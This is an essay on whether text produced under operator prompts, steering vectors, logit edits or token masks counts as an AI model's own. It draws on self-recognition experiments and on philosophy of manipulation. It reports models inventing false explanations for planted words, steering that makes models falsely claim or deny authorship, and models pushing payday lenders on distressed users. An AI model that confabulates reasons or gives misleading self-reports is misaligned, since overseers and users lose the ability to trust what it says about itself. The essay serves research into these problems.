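| Where the text was planted | Recognised it but went along with it | Resisted it without recognising it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| An earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

A model might deny writing a planted passage but keep arguing for the view in it, or accept the passage as its own and then drop the view. An operator who plants "Yes" at the start of a reply could get either response. Endorsement involves both claiming the text and holding the view, so asking the model only who wrote the word would miss whether it still agrees with the answer.

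Wang and colleagues found that a foreign style mainly affected whether models recognized text as not their own, while a foreign preference mainly affected whether they resisted it. A planted sentence that matches the model's style may therefore easily pass as the model's own. If it also matches the model's opinion, the model has little reason to disown or resist it.

Outside this controlled setting, models were less reliable at recognising their own work. When asked about records of programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim the successful ones as their own. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost everything, including most of its own successful work. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by accident, and removing the tags substantially changed how often it claimed the messages. A model's claim or denial is therefore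 not enough to establish who wrote a text.

### Replacing words during generation

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) had 19 open-weights models answer simple factual questions and, as they wrote, replaced every "the" in their answers with an unrelated word such as "scarf". Each model then continued from the altered text.

For all 19 models, the tokens after a swap were less predictable on average than those in an untouched answer. The share of replies that remarked on an odd word ranged from 1% to 46%. But fewer than 0.1% of replies stated that a word had been replaced, and most became incoherent or fixated on the strange word. Models that commented usually gave an innocent explanation. Gemma 3 27B claimed it had added "scarf" to be playful, and Qwen2.5-14B attributed "doormat" to a typo in the user's question.

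The models were fairly small, and Cetoli did not ask them whether anyone had tampered with their words. Their false explanations still matter for endorsement because they show that a model can take responsibility for a word it had no part in choosing.

### What a logit edit or a mask leaves behind

Planted and swapped words are only a proxy for logit edits and token masks. A planted passage can be in another author's style, and the model would almost never write "scarf" in place of "the". A logit edit or a mask selects from tokens to which the model gave some probability, so the result is usually less conspicuous. Detection rates for planted text therefore probably overstate how often models would detect a moderate logit edit.

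We can show without an experiment that a model cannot always tell whether a single token was forced. Suppose one shop uses a mask to force "Yes" as the first word about the washing machine and then lets the model write freely. Another shop has no mask, but the sampler happens to draw "Yes", as it does in one conversation in five. If the conversations are otherwise the same, the model processes the same tokens in both and computes the same activations, apart from rounding. It must therefore give the same probabilities to every possible answer to "Did you mean that?", and no amount of training could teach it to tell the two conversations apart.

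The model could at best estimate how likely a mask is. "Yes" is certain with the mask and has a probability of 0.20 without it, so seeing "Yes" multiplies the odds of a mask by 5. If half of all shops used this mask, the right estimate would rise from 1/2 to 5/6. For the fragile espresso machine, the estimate would hardly move, because the model would say "Yes" with probability 0.99 even without the mask.

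The KL divergence of this mask is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. For a mask, the KL divergence measures how much evidence each permitted token gives that the mask was there. The easiest masks to detect therefore aren't always the ones that matter most. The harmless ban on "pot" in the soup recipe leaves far more evidence than the ban on "not" that reverses the shop's advice.

Evidence of a token mask adds up over a long reply, so a model might notice that it had avoided a common word for several paragraphs. An output schema may also come with a prompt that describes the format, as Anthropic's does. But a mask that acts once and without explanation leaves only the resulting word as evidence, whereas a prompt leaves its text in the conversation and a steering vector can leave altered activations that the model can use when generating later tokens. These differences in the traces an operator leaves are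 separate from the question of who wrote the text.

### Steering what a model claims as its own

Even a model that could detect every intervention would give unreliable reports if the operator could also edit those reports. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) showed how to edit them. Without steering, the model was only modestly good at recognising its own writing. Across four datasets, it gave its own text a higher probability of authorship than a human's text in 52% to 66% of comparisons.

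The researchers made a vector from 290 pairs of texts that the model had judged correctly, subtracting its activations for human writing from its activations for its own writing. Adding the vector at a middle layer with the right strength made the model claim authorship 100% of the time, whoever had written the text, and subtracting it made the model deny authorship just as consistently. Adding the vector at the layer where it worked best had no effect on an unrelated yes-or-no task, so the vector did more than make the model agreeable. In open-ended conversations, the steered model also made up reasons for its claims.

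The vector worked even when the researchers applied it only to the text under discussion, not to the model's answer. A shop could therefore steer the model while it processes the recommendation, switch the vector off before the customer's question, and still get the answer the shop wanted. Switching off a vector makes the endorsement test fairer only if the altered activations from earlier in the conversation are also removed.

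*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) found a similar weakness in how models keep track of whose turn it is. The study placed the same prepared texts in the assistant's turn, the user's turn or a system message. In 13 of 25 open-weights models, the activations distinguished the assistant's turn from the other two. Seven of those 13 could also identify which messages were theirs, and none of the other 12 could. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, attributed a text to itself with probability 0.77 when it was in the assistant's turn and at most 0.07 elsewhere.

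The model had not written any of these texts, so the mark depends on the turn in which a text appears, whoever wrote it. This explains how a sentence that the shop's website pastes into the reply could pass the endorsement test while failing the other four. Small formatting details can also matter. When the researchers left an empty reasoning block out of the earlier assistant turn, Qwen's probability of claiming the text fell from 0.79 to 0.10.

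They then edited the mark in six of the seven models that recognised their messages. Replacing the values along eight directions per layer with those for a user's message reduced the models' claims of authorship of their own messages to at most 7%. Giving a user's message the assistant's values made every model more likely to claim it, though some only slightly. The models still reported the last number in the text correctly at least 93% of the time, so the edit changed whose text it seemed to be without making the text unreadable.

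The edit also affected behaviour in a guessing game where nobody asked about authorship. One player announces that they have chosen a secret number, and the other guesses it. Changing the mark on the announcement could change which player the model took itself to be. Li and colleagues thus found a mark that helps the model distinguish its own messages from the user's, but an operator with access to the activations can change it.

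A model's statement that it stands by a recommendation is evidence only when we have independent reasons to think that the operator didn't interfere with the statement, and those reasons usually come from the operator's records. Even if some of these statements are faked, others may still have value. If a shop has only written a prompt, nobody has edited the model's activations, and the statement may be sincere in whatever sense a model's words can be. But the prompt could also include the instruction "If customers ask, say that you stand by the recommendation."

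### How much endorsement can show

A model's report of interference is stronger evidence than the absence of a report. Suppose that shops steer half of all replies, and that their models detect steering 20% of the time with no false alarms, as Claude Opus 4.1 did at its best. A report of interference would then always be correct, but the absence of one would lower the chance of steering only from 50% to 44%.

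Even when a model reports interference, it may be wrong. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. If that were the rate and operators steered only one reply in a hundred, about 94% of the models' reports of interference would be false.

A fairer test would be to remove the operator's intervention, show the model the recommendation in a new conversation, and ask whether it agrees and why, rather than asking it to trace the origin of its words. A new conversation is needed because Claude Opus 4.5 often went along with a planted opening that it had recognised as not its own. Asking several times with different wording would also keep a single unrepresentative answer from deciding the result.

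This procedure measures agreement, which can be worth knowing. A minister who reads out an aide's speech and sincerely stands by it has adopted it, and we reasonably hold the minister to it. But the model would also agree with a sensible sentence from a newspaper without being its author. Asking the unaltered model repeatedly, in fresh conversations, what it thinks of a recommendation is the expression test, because it looks for views that the model shows across contexts. The forced "Yes" about the espresso machine would pass, because the model favours that warranty anyway, while the forced "Yes" about the washing machine would probably fail.

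## Whether the place of an intervention matters when the text is the same

Suppose two shops' AI assistants recommend the same warranty in the same words and with the same probability, but one shop used a prompt and the other used a steering vector. Customers can't see any difference, and the assistants can't reliably report one. If the prompted recommendation is still more the model's own, it must be because of how each shop produced the recommendation.

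Philosophers have argued over a similar question about people for almost twenty years. If a pill and a conversation would leave somebody equally calm, does it matter which one is used? The debate is mostly about right and wrong, but several of its arguments depend on whether the resulting thoughts are still the person's own.

### The parity principle

According to the philosopher Neil Levy's *parity principle*, the moral status of an intervention depends only on how it affects the agent, not on whether the effect comes from a drug, an electrode or a lecture. These effects include more than behaviour. If a drug and a lecture both make somebody calmer, but only the drug leaves them unable to get angry at an injustice, Levy can object to the drug alone. Under this principle, the two shops could differ morally even though their assistants wrote the same text, but only if they affected the model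 differently, such as in how it would now respond to a customer with a good reason not to buy.

Heinrichs (2017), in *Against Strong Ethical Parity*, quotes two versions of the principle. The strong version relies on Andy Clark and David Chalmers's *extended mind* thesis, which holds that objects outside the body can be parts of a mind. Their example is Otto, who uses a notebook for things that other people remember. Levy reasons that if the notebook is part of Otto's mind, altering it is morally on a par with altering his brain, other things being equal. Heinrichs replies that this follows only if everything that contributes to a mind has the same moral value, which is hard to believe. Hiding the paper you are doing sums on seems less serious than disabling the part of your brain that calculates.

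The weak version does not rely on the idea of the extended mind. It puts the two sorts of alteration on a par only to the extent that our reasons for objecting to one also apply to the other. To apply it, we still have to find those reasons and check each of them.

### Direct and indirect influence

Levy defends the principle against two legal scholars, Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel. As Levy summarises their case, direct interventions bypass a person's psychological capacities, so the person has less control over the resulting states, and those states reflect less of who the person is.

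This argument needs a definition of "direct", and the obvious ones fail. Bublitz rejects two of them in a comment that Focquaert and Schermer (2015) reply to in *Moral Enhancement*. Direct interventions can't be those that target the brain and not the mind, because every change to a mind is also a change to a brain. Nor can they be those with the shortest causal chain. People usually call a drug that produces psychedelic visions a direct intervention, and not a screen that shows the same patterns, even though light from the screen acts on the brain as soon as it reaches the eye, while the drug first has to pass through the gut and the blood.

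Bublitz instead defines indirect interventions as those that reach a person through the senses, and direct ones as those that take any other route. The route matters because people have more control over what they perceive than over electricity, magnetic fields or chemical changes in their brains. Bublitz suggests that this is true even of subconscious processing, because evolution shaped the brain to deal with sights and sounds. But the control is incomplete, since a heartbreaking story can still move people.

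*Why Means Matter* concludes from the same definition that the law should prohibit direct interventions without consent, with few exceptions, and should normally permit indirect ones, especially those that count as free speech.

Levy replies that influences people process psychologically can destroy as much control as direct interventions can, and that some direct interventions are harmless. He adds that indirect influences now threaten our autonomy far more often and more deeply, so the distinction isn't even a useful rule of thumb. The argument from frequency is weak, because advertising could do more damage than brain stimulation just by reaching more people. The argument from depth is stronger, because if a skilled manipulator can leave somebody with less control than an electrode would, a rule based on the route of influence will fail in the cases where we most need it.

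### Active and passive influence

Focquaert and Schermer would draw the line between active and passive interventions. An active intervention works only through the person's own effort, as in cognitive behavioural therapy, where the patient has to practise new ways of thinking. Deep brain stimulation is passive because the current works whether or not the patient does anything. They think people are less likely to reflect rationally on passive changes, since these can be abrupt or hard to notice.

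Bublitz objects that effort doesn't follow this pattern. Somebody who sits still through a film about refugees may come away with a new opinion on immigration. Somebody who takes LSD may spend the evening trying to make sense of their altered perceptions. A patient who sets the strength of their own brain stimulator is passive while the current flows, but has plenty of control. The problem arises when somebody else sets the strength without the patient's consent. Bublitz concludes that activity matters mainly as a sign of control, and Focquaert and Schermer largely agree.

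The legal scholar Elizabeth Shaw raises different problems in a comment to which Schermer and Focquaert (2015) also reply in *Moral Enhancement*. The speed of a change is a poor guide to whether it threatens autonomy. A drug could strengthen empathy slowly over months of weekly injections, leaving the patient many chances to stop, while a reckless driver might change for good after one visit to a ward for crash victims, and nobody would worry about that driver's autonomy.

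Shaw also describes influences that work through a person's understanding without giving them a good reason to change. A subliminal message works only if the person grasps its meaning at some level. A sugar pill might improve someone's self-control because a doctor lied about its contents. Shaw's own test is whether an intervention changes people by giving them good reasons to change. Schermer and Focquaert accept most of this. They place hypnosis near the passive end of a continuum and subliminal messages at the very end.

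Shaw's test can distinguish between two prompts even though both enter at the same place and the model interprets both. A shop that truthfully tells its assistant about a high repair rate gives it a good reason to recommend the warranty, but a shop that invents the rate is like the doctor with the sugar pill.

### The green walls

In *Neural and Environmental Modulation of Motivation*, Douglas compares two ways of reducing violence in a prison. In one, the superintendent announces that she will release into the corridors a visible, harmless spray that dampens aggressive impulses. In the other, she announces that she will paint the corridors a shade of green that has the same effect on anyone who sees it. Douglas expects many readers to object to the spray but not to the paint.

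Part of the objection may be that the spray enters people's bodies. To test this, Douglas imagines an antiviral spray that makes infected prisoners less contagious and has no mental effects. It enters the body in the same way, but most people would probably mind it less. So the calming spray's effect on the mind seems to be part of the problem, and the difficulty is to say why the paint's effect isn't:

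- The spray bypasses reason, but so does the paint. Green walls give nobody a reason to be calm, and Douglas assumes that they work through some brute subconscious process.
- Both methods are about equally open. The prisoners know about them and can see the spray as well as the walls, but they can't observe how either one calms them.
- Neither is easy to resist. Nobody can look at a green wall and decide not to see green. A prisoner could keep their eyes shut all day, but could also wear a gas mask.
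- The walls are the superintendent's to paint, while the prisoners' brains are not hers to alter. Douglas thinks that this either returns to the objection about bodies or assumes that the mental effect is wrong without explaining why.

That leaves three uncomfortable options. We could decide that the spray's mental effect is no worse than the paint's, that the paint is as objectionable as the spray, or that they differ in a way nobody can satisfactorily explain. Douglas doesn't choose one of these options in that chapter.

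Douglas, in *Protecting Minds* (2026), moves some way towards the second option. The book defends a right against some changes to our minds made by processes that don't respond to reasons for or against the change. Brain interventions without consent are the clearest violations, but Douglas also includes subliminal images and the loot boxes in computer games, which work by conditioning. Since a loot box reaches the player through the eyes, the right covers some psychological influences but not others.

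People seem to think that the means of an intervention matter. *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement* (Specker, Schermer and Reiner, 2017) reports a survey in which people were significantly more troubled by drugs than by methods without drugs. This supports Douglas's guess about readers' intuitions, but people who dislike drugs may be thinking of their bodies as much as their minds.

Input text can influence a model without giving it a reason. In Maczan's experiment, removing the markers that divide a conversation into turns made disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" less common, though the markers give a model no reason to make them. An operator could similarly look for wording or formatting that makes a model more favorable toward warranties without telling it anything about them. This influence would enter as input text, but it would bypass the model's assessment of reasons almost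 as completely as a steering vector does.

### Which premises apply to a model

Shaw distinguishes between a loss of autonomy and a failure to respect someone as an autonomous agent, which helps to sort these arguments. Suppose a woman's hormone levels fall naturally, and risky activities begin to appeal to her less. She didn't consent to the change, but she is no less autonomous than before. If somebody deliberately lowers her hormone levels to manipulate her, that person fails to respect her as an autonomous agent, even if the change in her is the same.

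Complaints about disrespect depend on the woman's right to decide what happens to her. Complaints about lost control depend only on how she now responds to reasons. The second sort carries over to models much more easily:

| Premise in the human debate | Does it apply to a model? |
|---|---|
| Direct influence leaves less control | Yes, if control means that the answer would change with the reasons |
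| The result reflects the person less | Yes, once we decide whose traits count as the model's |
| Evolution shaped the brain to process what the senses deliver | Roughly, with training in place of evolution and text in place of the senses |
| Influence should work by giving good reasons | Yes, for judging how the model reached its answer |
| Nobody should alter a mind without consent | Only if a model can consent and has a right to refuse |
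| Nobody should invade another person's body | No |

The premise about evolution is the best argument for treating prompts differently from steering. Training shaped models to compute from text, so they should handle a slanted sentence better than a slanted activation. This fits Braun and colleagues' results, in which strong vectors damaged the summaries. But processing a prompt well doesn't guarantee that a model will resist it. The models promoted payday lenders to people in financial distress in almost every trial.

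The premise about bodies matters because it may explain much of what people dislike about the calming spray. A shop that steers an open-weights model on its own computers puts nothing into anyone's body, and the activations are as much the shop's to change as the walls are the superintendent's. Someone who objects to the spray only because prisoners inhale it can't object to steering for the same reason.

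The premise about consent may depend on whether models are conscious, because many philosophers would say that only a being with experiences can have an interest in what happens to its mind. The premises about control and reasons don't depend on consciousness, and we can test them by changing what the customer says and seeing whether the advice changes.

A token mask fits badly into this scheme. Bublitz calls an intervention direct if it reaches the mind by a route other than the senses, but a mask doesn't reach the model's activations when it first acts. The forced word enters them at the next step as ordinary text. It is as if somebody played a recording of your voice through a loudspeaker, and you heard it and carried on from there.

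### Two rankings

We can therefore rank interventions by place in two ways, and they give nearly opposite results. One ranking concerns how much the operator leaves to the model, and the other how deeply the operator enters the process that produces the text:

| Intervention | What it leaves to the model | How far it enters the current computation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt: "recommend it" | The arguments, and the chance to object | Affects every layer, but as text |
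| Moderate steering vector | The wording, and the verdict if a reason is strong enough | Alters the activations themselves |
| 3 added to the logit of "Yes" | A smaller chance of "No", and the rest of the reply | Not at all |
| Mask that allows only "Yes" | Nothing at that step, then the rest of the reply | Not at all |

The tight mask comes last in the first ranking because the mask alone determines the word. In the second ranking, steering is the most intrusive because it changes what the model computes about the warranty, whereas the mask only overrides the result of that computation.

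An experiment on patients separates the two effects unusually clearly. The neuroscientist Michel Desmurget and colleagues (2009) electrically stimulated the brains of seven people who were awake during surgery. Stimulating the right inferior parietal region, towards the back of the brain, gave patients a strong desire to move their left hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the same region on the left made them want to move their lips and talk. With a stronger current, they believed they had moved, although recordings showed no muscle activity. Stimulating the premotor region, further forward, made patients' mouths and limbs move, but they firmly denied having moved.

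Yong (2009), in *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*, describes a man who reported a desire to lick his lips after a weak current to the parietal region. After a stronger current, he said, "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?" Another patient's wrist, fingers and elbow flexed under premotor stimulation, but when the surgeons asked, he said he had felt nothing.

The premotor current resembles a mask because it produced an action without changing the patient's intentions, while the parietal current resembles steering because it produced the intention itself. Which current interfered more with the patient probably depends on whether we have in mind his control over his actions or the source of his desires. The premotor patient had very little to do with his arm's movement, but his desires were still his own. The parietal patient took a desire produced by the current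 to be his own.

The patients' reports followed the parietal activity, not the movements. A patient would have claimed words he never spoke and denied a movement his arm made. Similarly, Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4.1 more readily accepted the planted word "bread" after the matching concept was injected. Intervening deeper in the process can therefore make a result look more like the agent's own, at least to the agent.

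The comparison has limits besides the small number of patients. The parietal current produced no movement, while a steered model goes on to write the sentence. The patients were unaware of their forced movements, while a model processes a forced word and continues from it. The experiment also provides no evidence about gentle steering. Yong contrasts the experiment with one by Itzhak Fried in 1991, in which stimulating the supplementary motor area produced urges that felt irrepressible and alien to the patients' own will. A planted intention doesn't always feel like the patient's own, so even in people the effect depends on exactly where the current goes.

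The first ranking seems more relevant to who wrote the words of a text, and the second to whose opinion they express. If the shop forces a "Yes", it has written that word, but if it steers the model towards a view the shop chose, the model still generates the wording.

### The regress to training

The objection to steering seems to apply to everything the model writes. It holds that a steered recommendation is less the model's own because the shop installed the inclination behind it. But the developer installed inclinations too, through training, which adjusts the model's weights in small numerical steps that the model doesn't agree to.

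Derk Pereboom's *four-case argument* raises the same problem for people. Its target is *compatibilism*, the view that people can be responsible for their actions even if earlier causes determine everything they do. In each case, Professor Plum kills Ms. White for selfish reasons. The cases differ only in how he came to reason selfishly, and each has a rough equivalent for a model that recommends warranties:

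| Case | What made Plum selfish | Equivalent for the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists alter his brain while he reasons | The shop steers it during the conversation |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life | The developer trained it from the start to sell |
| 3 | His upbringing encouraged selfish reasoning | Its training texts were full of sales talk |
| 4 | Ordinary causes, with nobody aiming at the result | Ordinary training happened to make it keen on warranties |

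Plum meets the conditions that leading compatibilists set for moral responsibility. Demetriou (2010) reports in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument* that Plum acts in character, that no irresistible desire drives him, and that his reasoning is moderately responsive to reasons, as guidance control requires. He would usually have acted morally if his selfish reasons had been weaker. Yet most people think he isn't responsible in Case 1. Pereboom's explanation is that causes beyond Plum's control determined what he did. Pereboom argues that the same is true in Case 4, so Plum isn't responsible there either, and neither is anyone else in a world where earlier causes determine everything.

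A compatibilist can reply in two ways. The *hard-line* reply accepts that the cases are alike and holds that Plum is responsible in all of them. Fischer takes a version of this line, arguing that Plum is responsible but not blameworthy in Case 1. The *soft-line* reply accepts that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1 and looks for a relevant difference between that case and ordinary life.

Demetriou thinks Case 1 is ambiguous, because the neuroscientists produce Plum's "every state from moment to moment" but Plum is also supposed to regulate his own behaviour. If Plum controls what he does, the manipulation is too weak to excuse him, and the hard-line reply works. If the neuroscientists control it, Plum has no control and fails the compatibilists' conditions. Manipulation of this kind removes his agency, whereas programming or upbringing that finished long ago need not. Buckareff reaches a similar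 conclusion in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, arguing that direct manipulation changes the causal process so that it no longer counts as an exercise of the person's intentional agency.

If this is right, the difference in timing between training and steering could stop the regress. The developer finished shaping the model before the customer arrived, while the shop adds a vector as the model writes.

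However, few steering vectors resemble the neuroscientists in Pereboom's original Case 1, who produce Plum's every state. A moderate vector shifts the model's assessment, and the later layers still compute the reply. Pereboom has since revised the case in a similar way, so that the neuroscientists only make Plum reason more selfishly than he otherwise would. The revised Plum clearly keeps some agency, but it is also less obvious that he isn't responsible.

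Turyn (2026), in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, offers a soft-line reply that suits the revised case better. A glass wrapped in bubble wrap is still fragile, but the wrapping can stop it from breaking. Philosophers say the wrapping *masks* the fragility, a sense of the word unrelated to token masks. Turyn argues that the neuroscientists mask Plum's ability to decide based on reasons. He still has the ability, but their interference stops it from working as it normally would. Ordinary causes don't do this, even if they determine what he decides.

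This gives a fairly natural account of steering. When the shop switches its vector off, the model goes back to giving its usual advice, so the ability was there all along. Turyn also holds that masking comes in degrees, as bubble wrap can be thin or thick. A mild vector that still lets a customer's free guarantee change the advice masks the ability slightly, and a strong one that hardly ever does masks it heavily. On this account, training creates the ability that the vector masks.

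### A vector that never switches off

Suppose the shop adds the same vector at every token of every conversation, from the day it opens until the day it closes. Many models compute part of a layer's output as $Wa + b$, where $a$ comes from the preceding steps and $W$ and $b$ are learned weights. Adding a steering vector $\lambda v$ to that output gives

$$(Wa + b) + \lambda v = Wa + (b + \lambda v)$$

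The left side describes steering, and the right side describes a model with slightly different weights. The shop could replace $b$ with $b + \lambda v$ in the model's file, delete the steering program and get the same activations, apart from rounding. (If the model has no $b$ at that point, the shop can add one.) The intervention would then end before the first customer arrived, as training does.

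The shop can't make the model's reply to a customer more the model's own by storing a number in a different file. Timing alone therefore can't distinguish steering from training. Turyn's account has the same problem, because under it the vector is wrapping on the left side of the equation and part of the glass on the right.

The opposite arrangement is also a problem for the appeal to timing. Suppose a shop fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model before each conversation, using what it knows about the customer's weaknesses. The shop intervenes entirely in advance, yet it resembles the neuroscientists with their buttons more than a developer who trained one model for everybody. The relevant difference may be whether the operator keeps choosing the outcome for each case, rather than when it intervenes. The shop makes such choices if it switches on a vector only when a customer hesitates, but not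 if it keeps the vector constant.

Training also differs from steering in that it adjusts many weights together, so the later layers learn to work with what the earlier ones produce. An operator normally adds a steering vector to a model that never learned to use it. This difference matters for strong vectors but hardly for mild ones.

The other difference is whether the intervention overrides an existing habit. The shop's vector overrides the assistant's habit of giving measured advice about warranties, while the training that created this habit had no earlier one to displace. This stops the regress, but only for the training that formed the character we take as the standard. If the developer later fine-tunes the finished assistant to sell, it overrides that character just as the shop did. And anyone who takes the original text-predicting network as the standard can say that the training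 that made it an assistant was also an override.

A hard-liner can avoid choosing a standard by holding that a reply is the model's own if the process behind it responds properly to reasons, no matter who shaped that process or when. The mild vector and the developer's training can then both pass, and the strong vector fails for the same reason that heavy-handed training would. The drawback is that a shop can build a persuasive sales model, leave it just responsive enough to back down when a customer mentions a guarantee, and truthfully say that the sales pitch is the model's own, though the shop would still be answerable for having built it.
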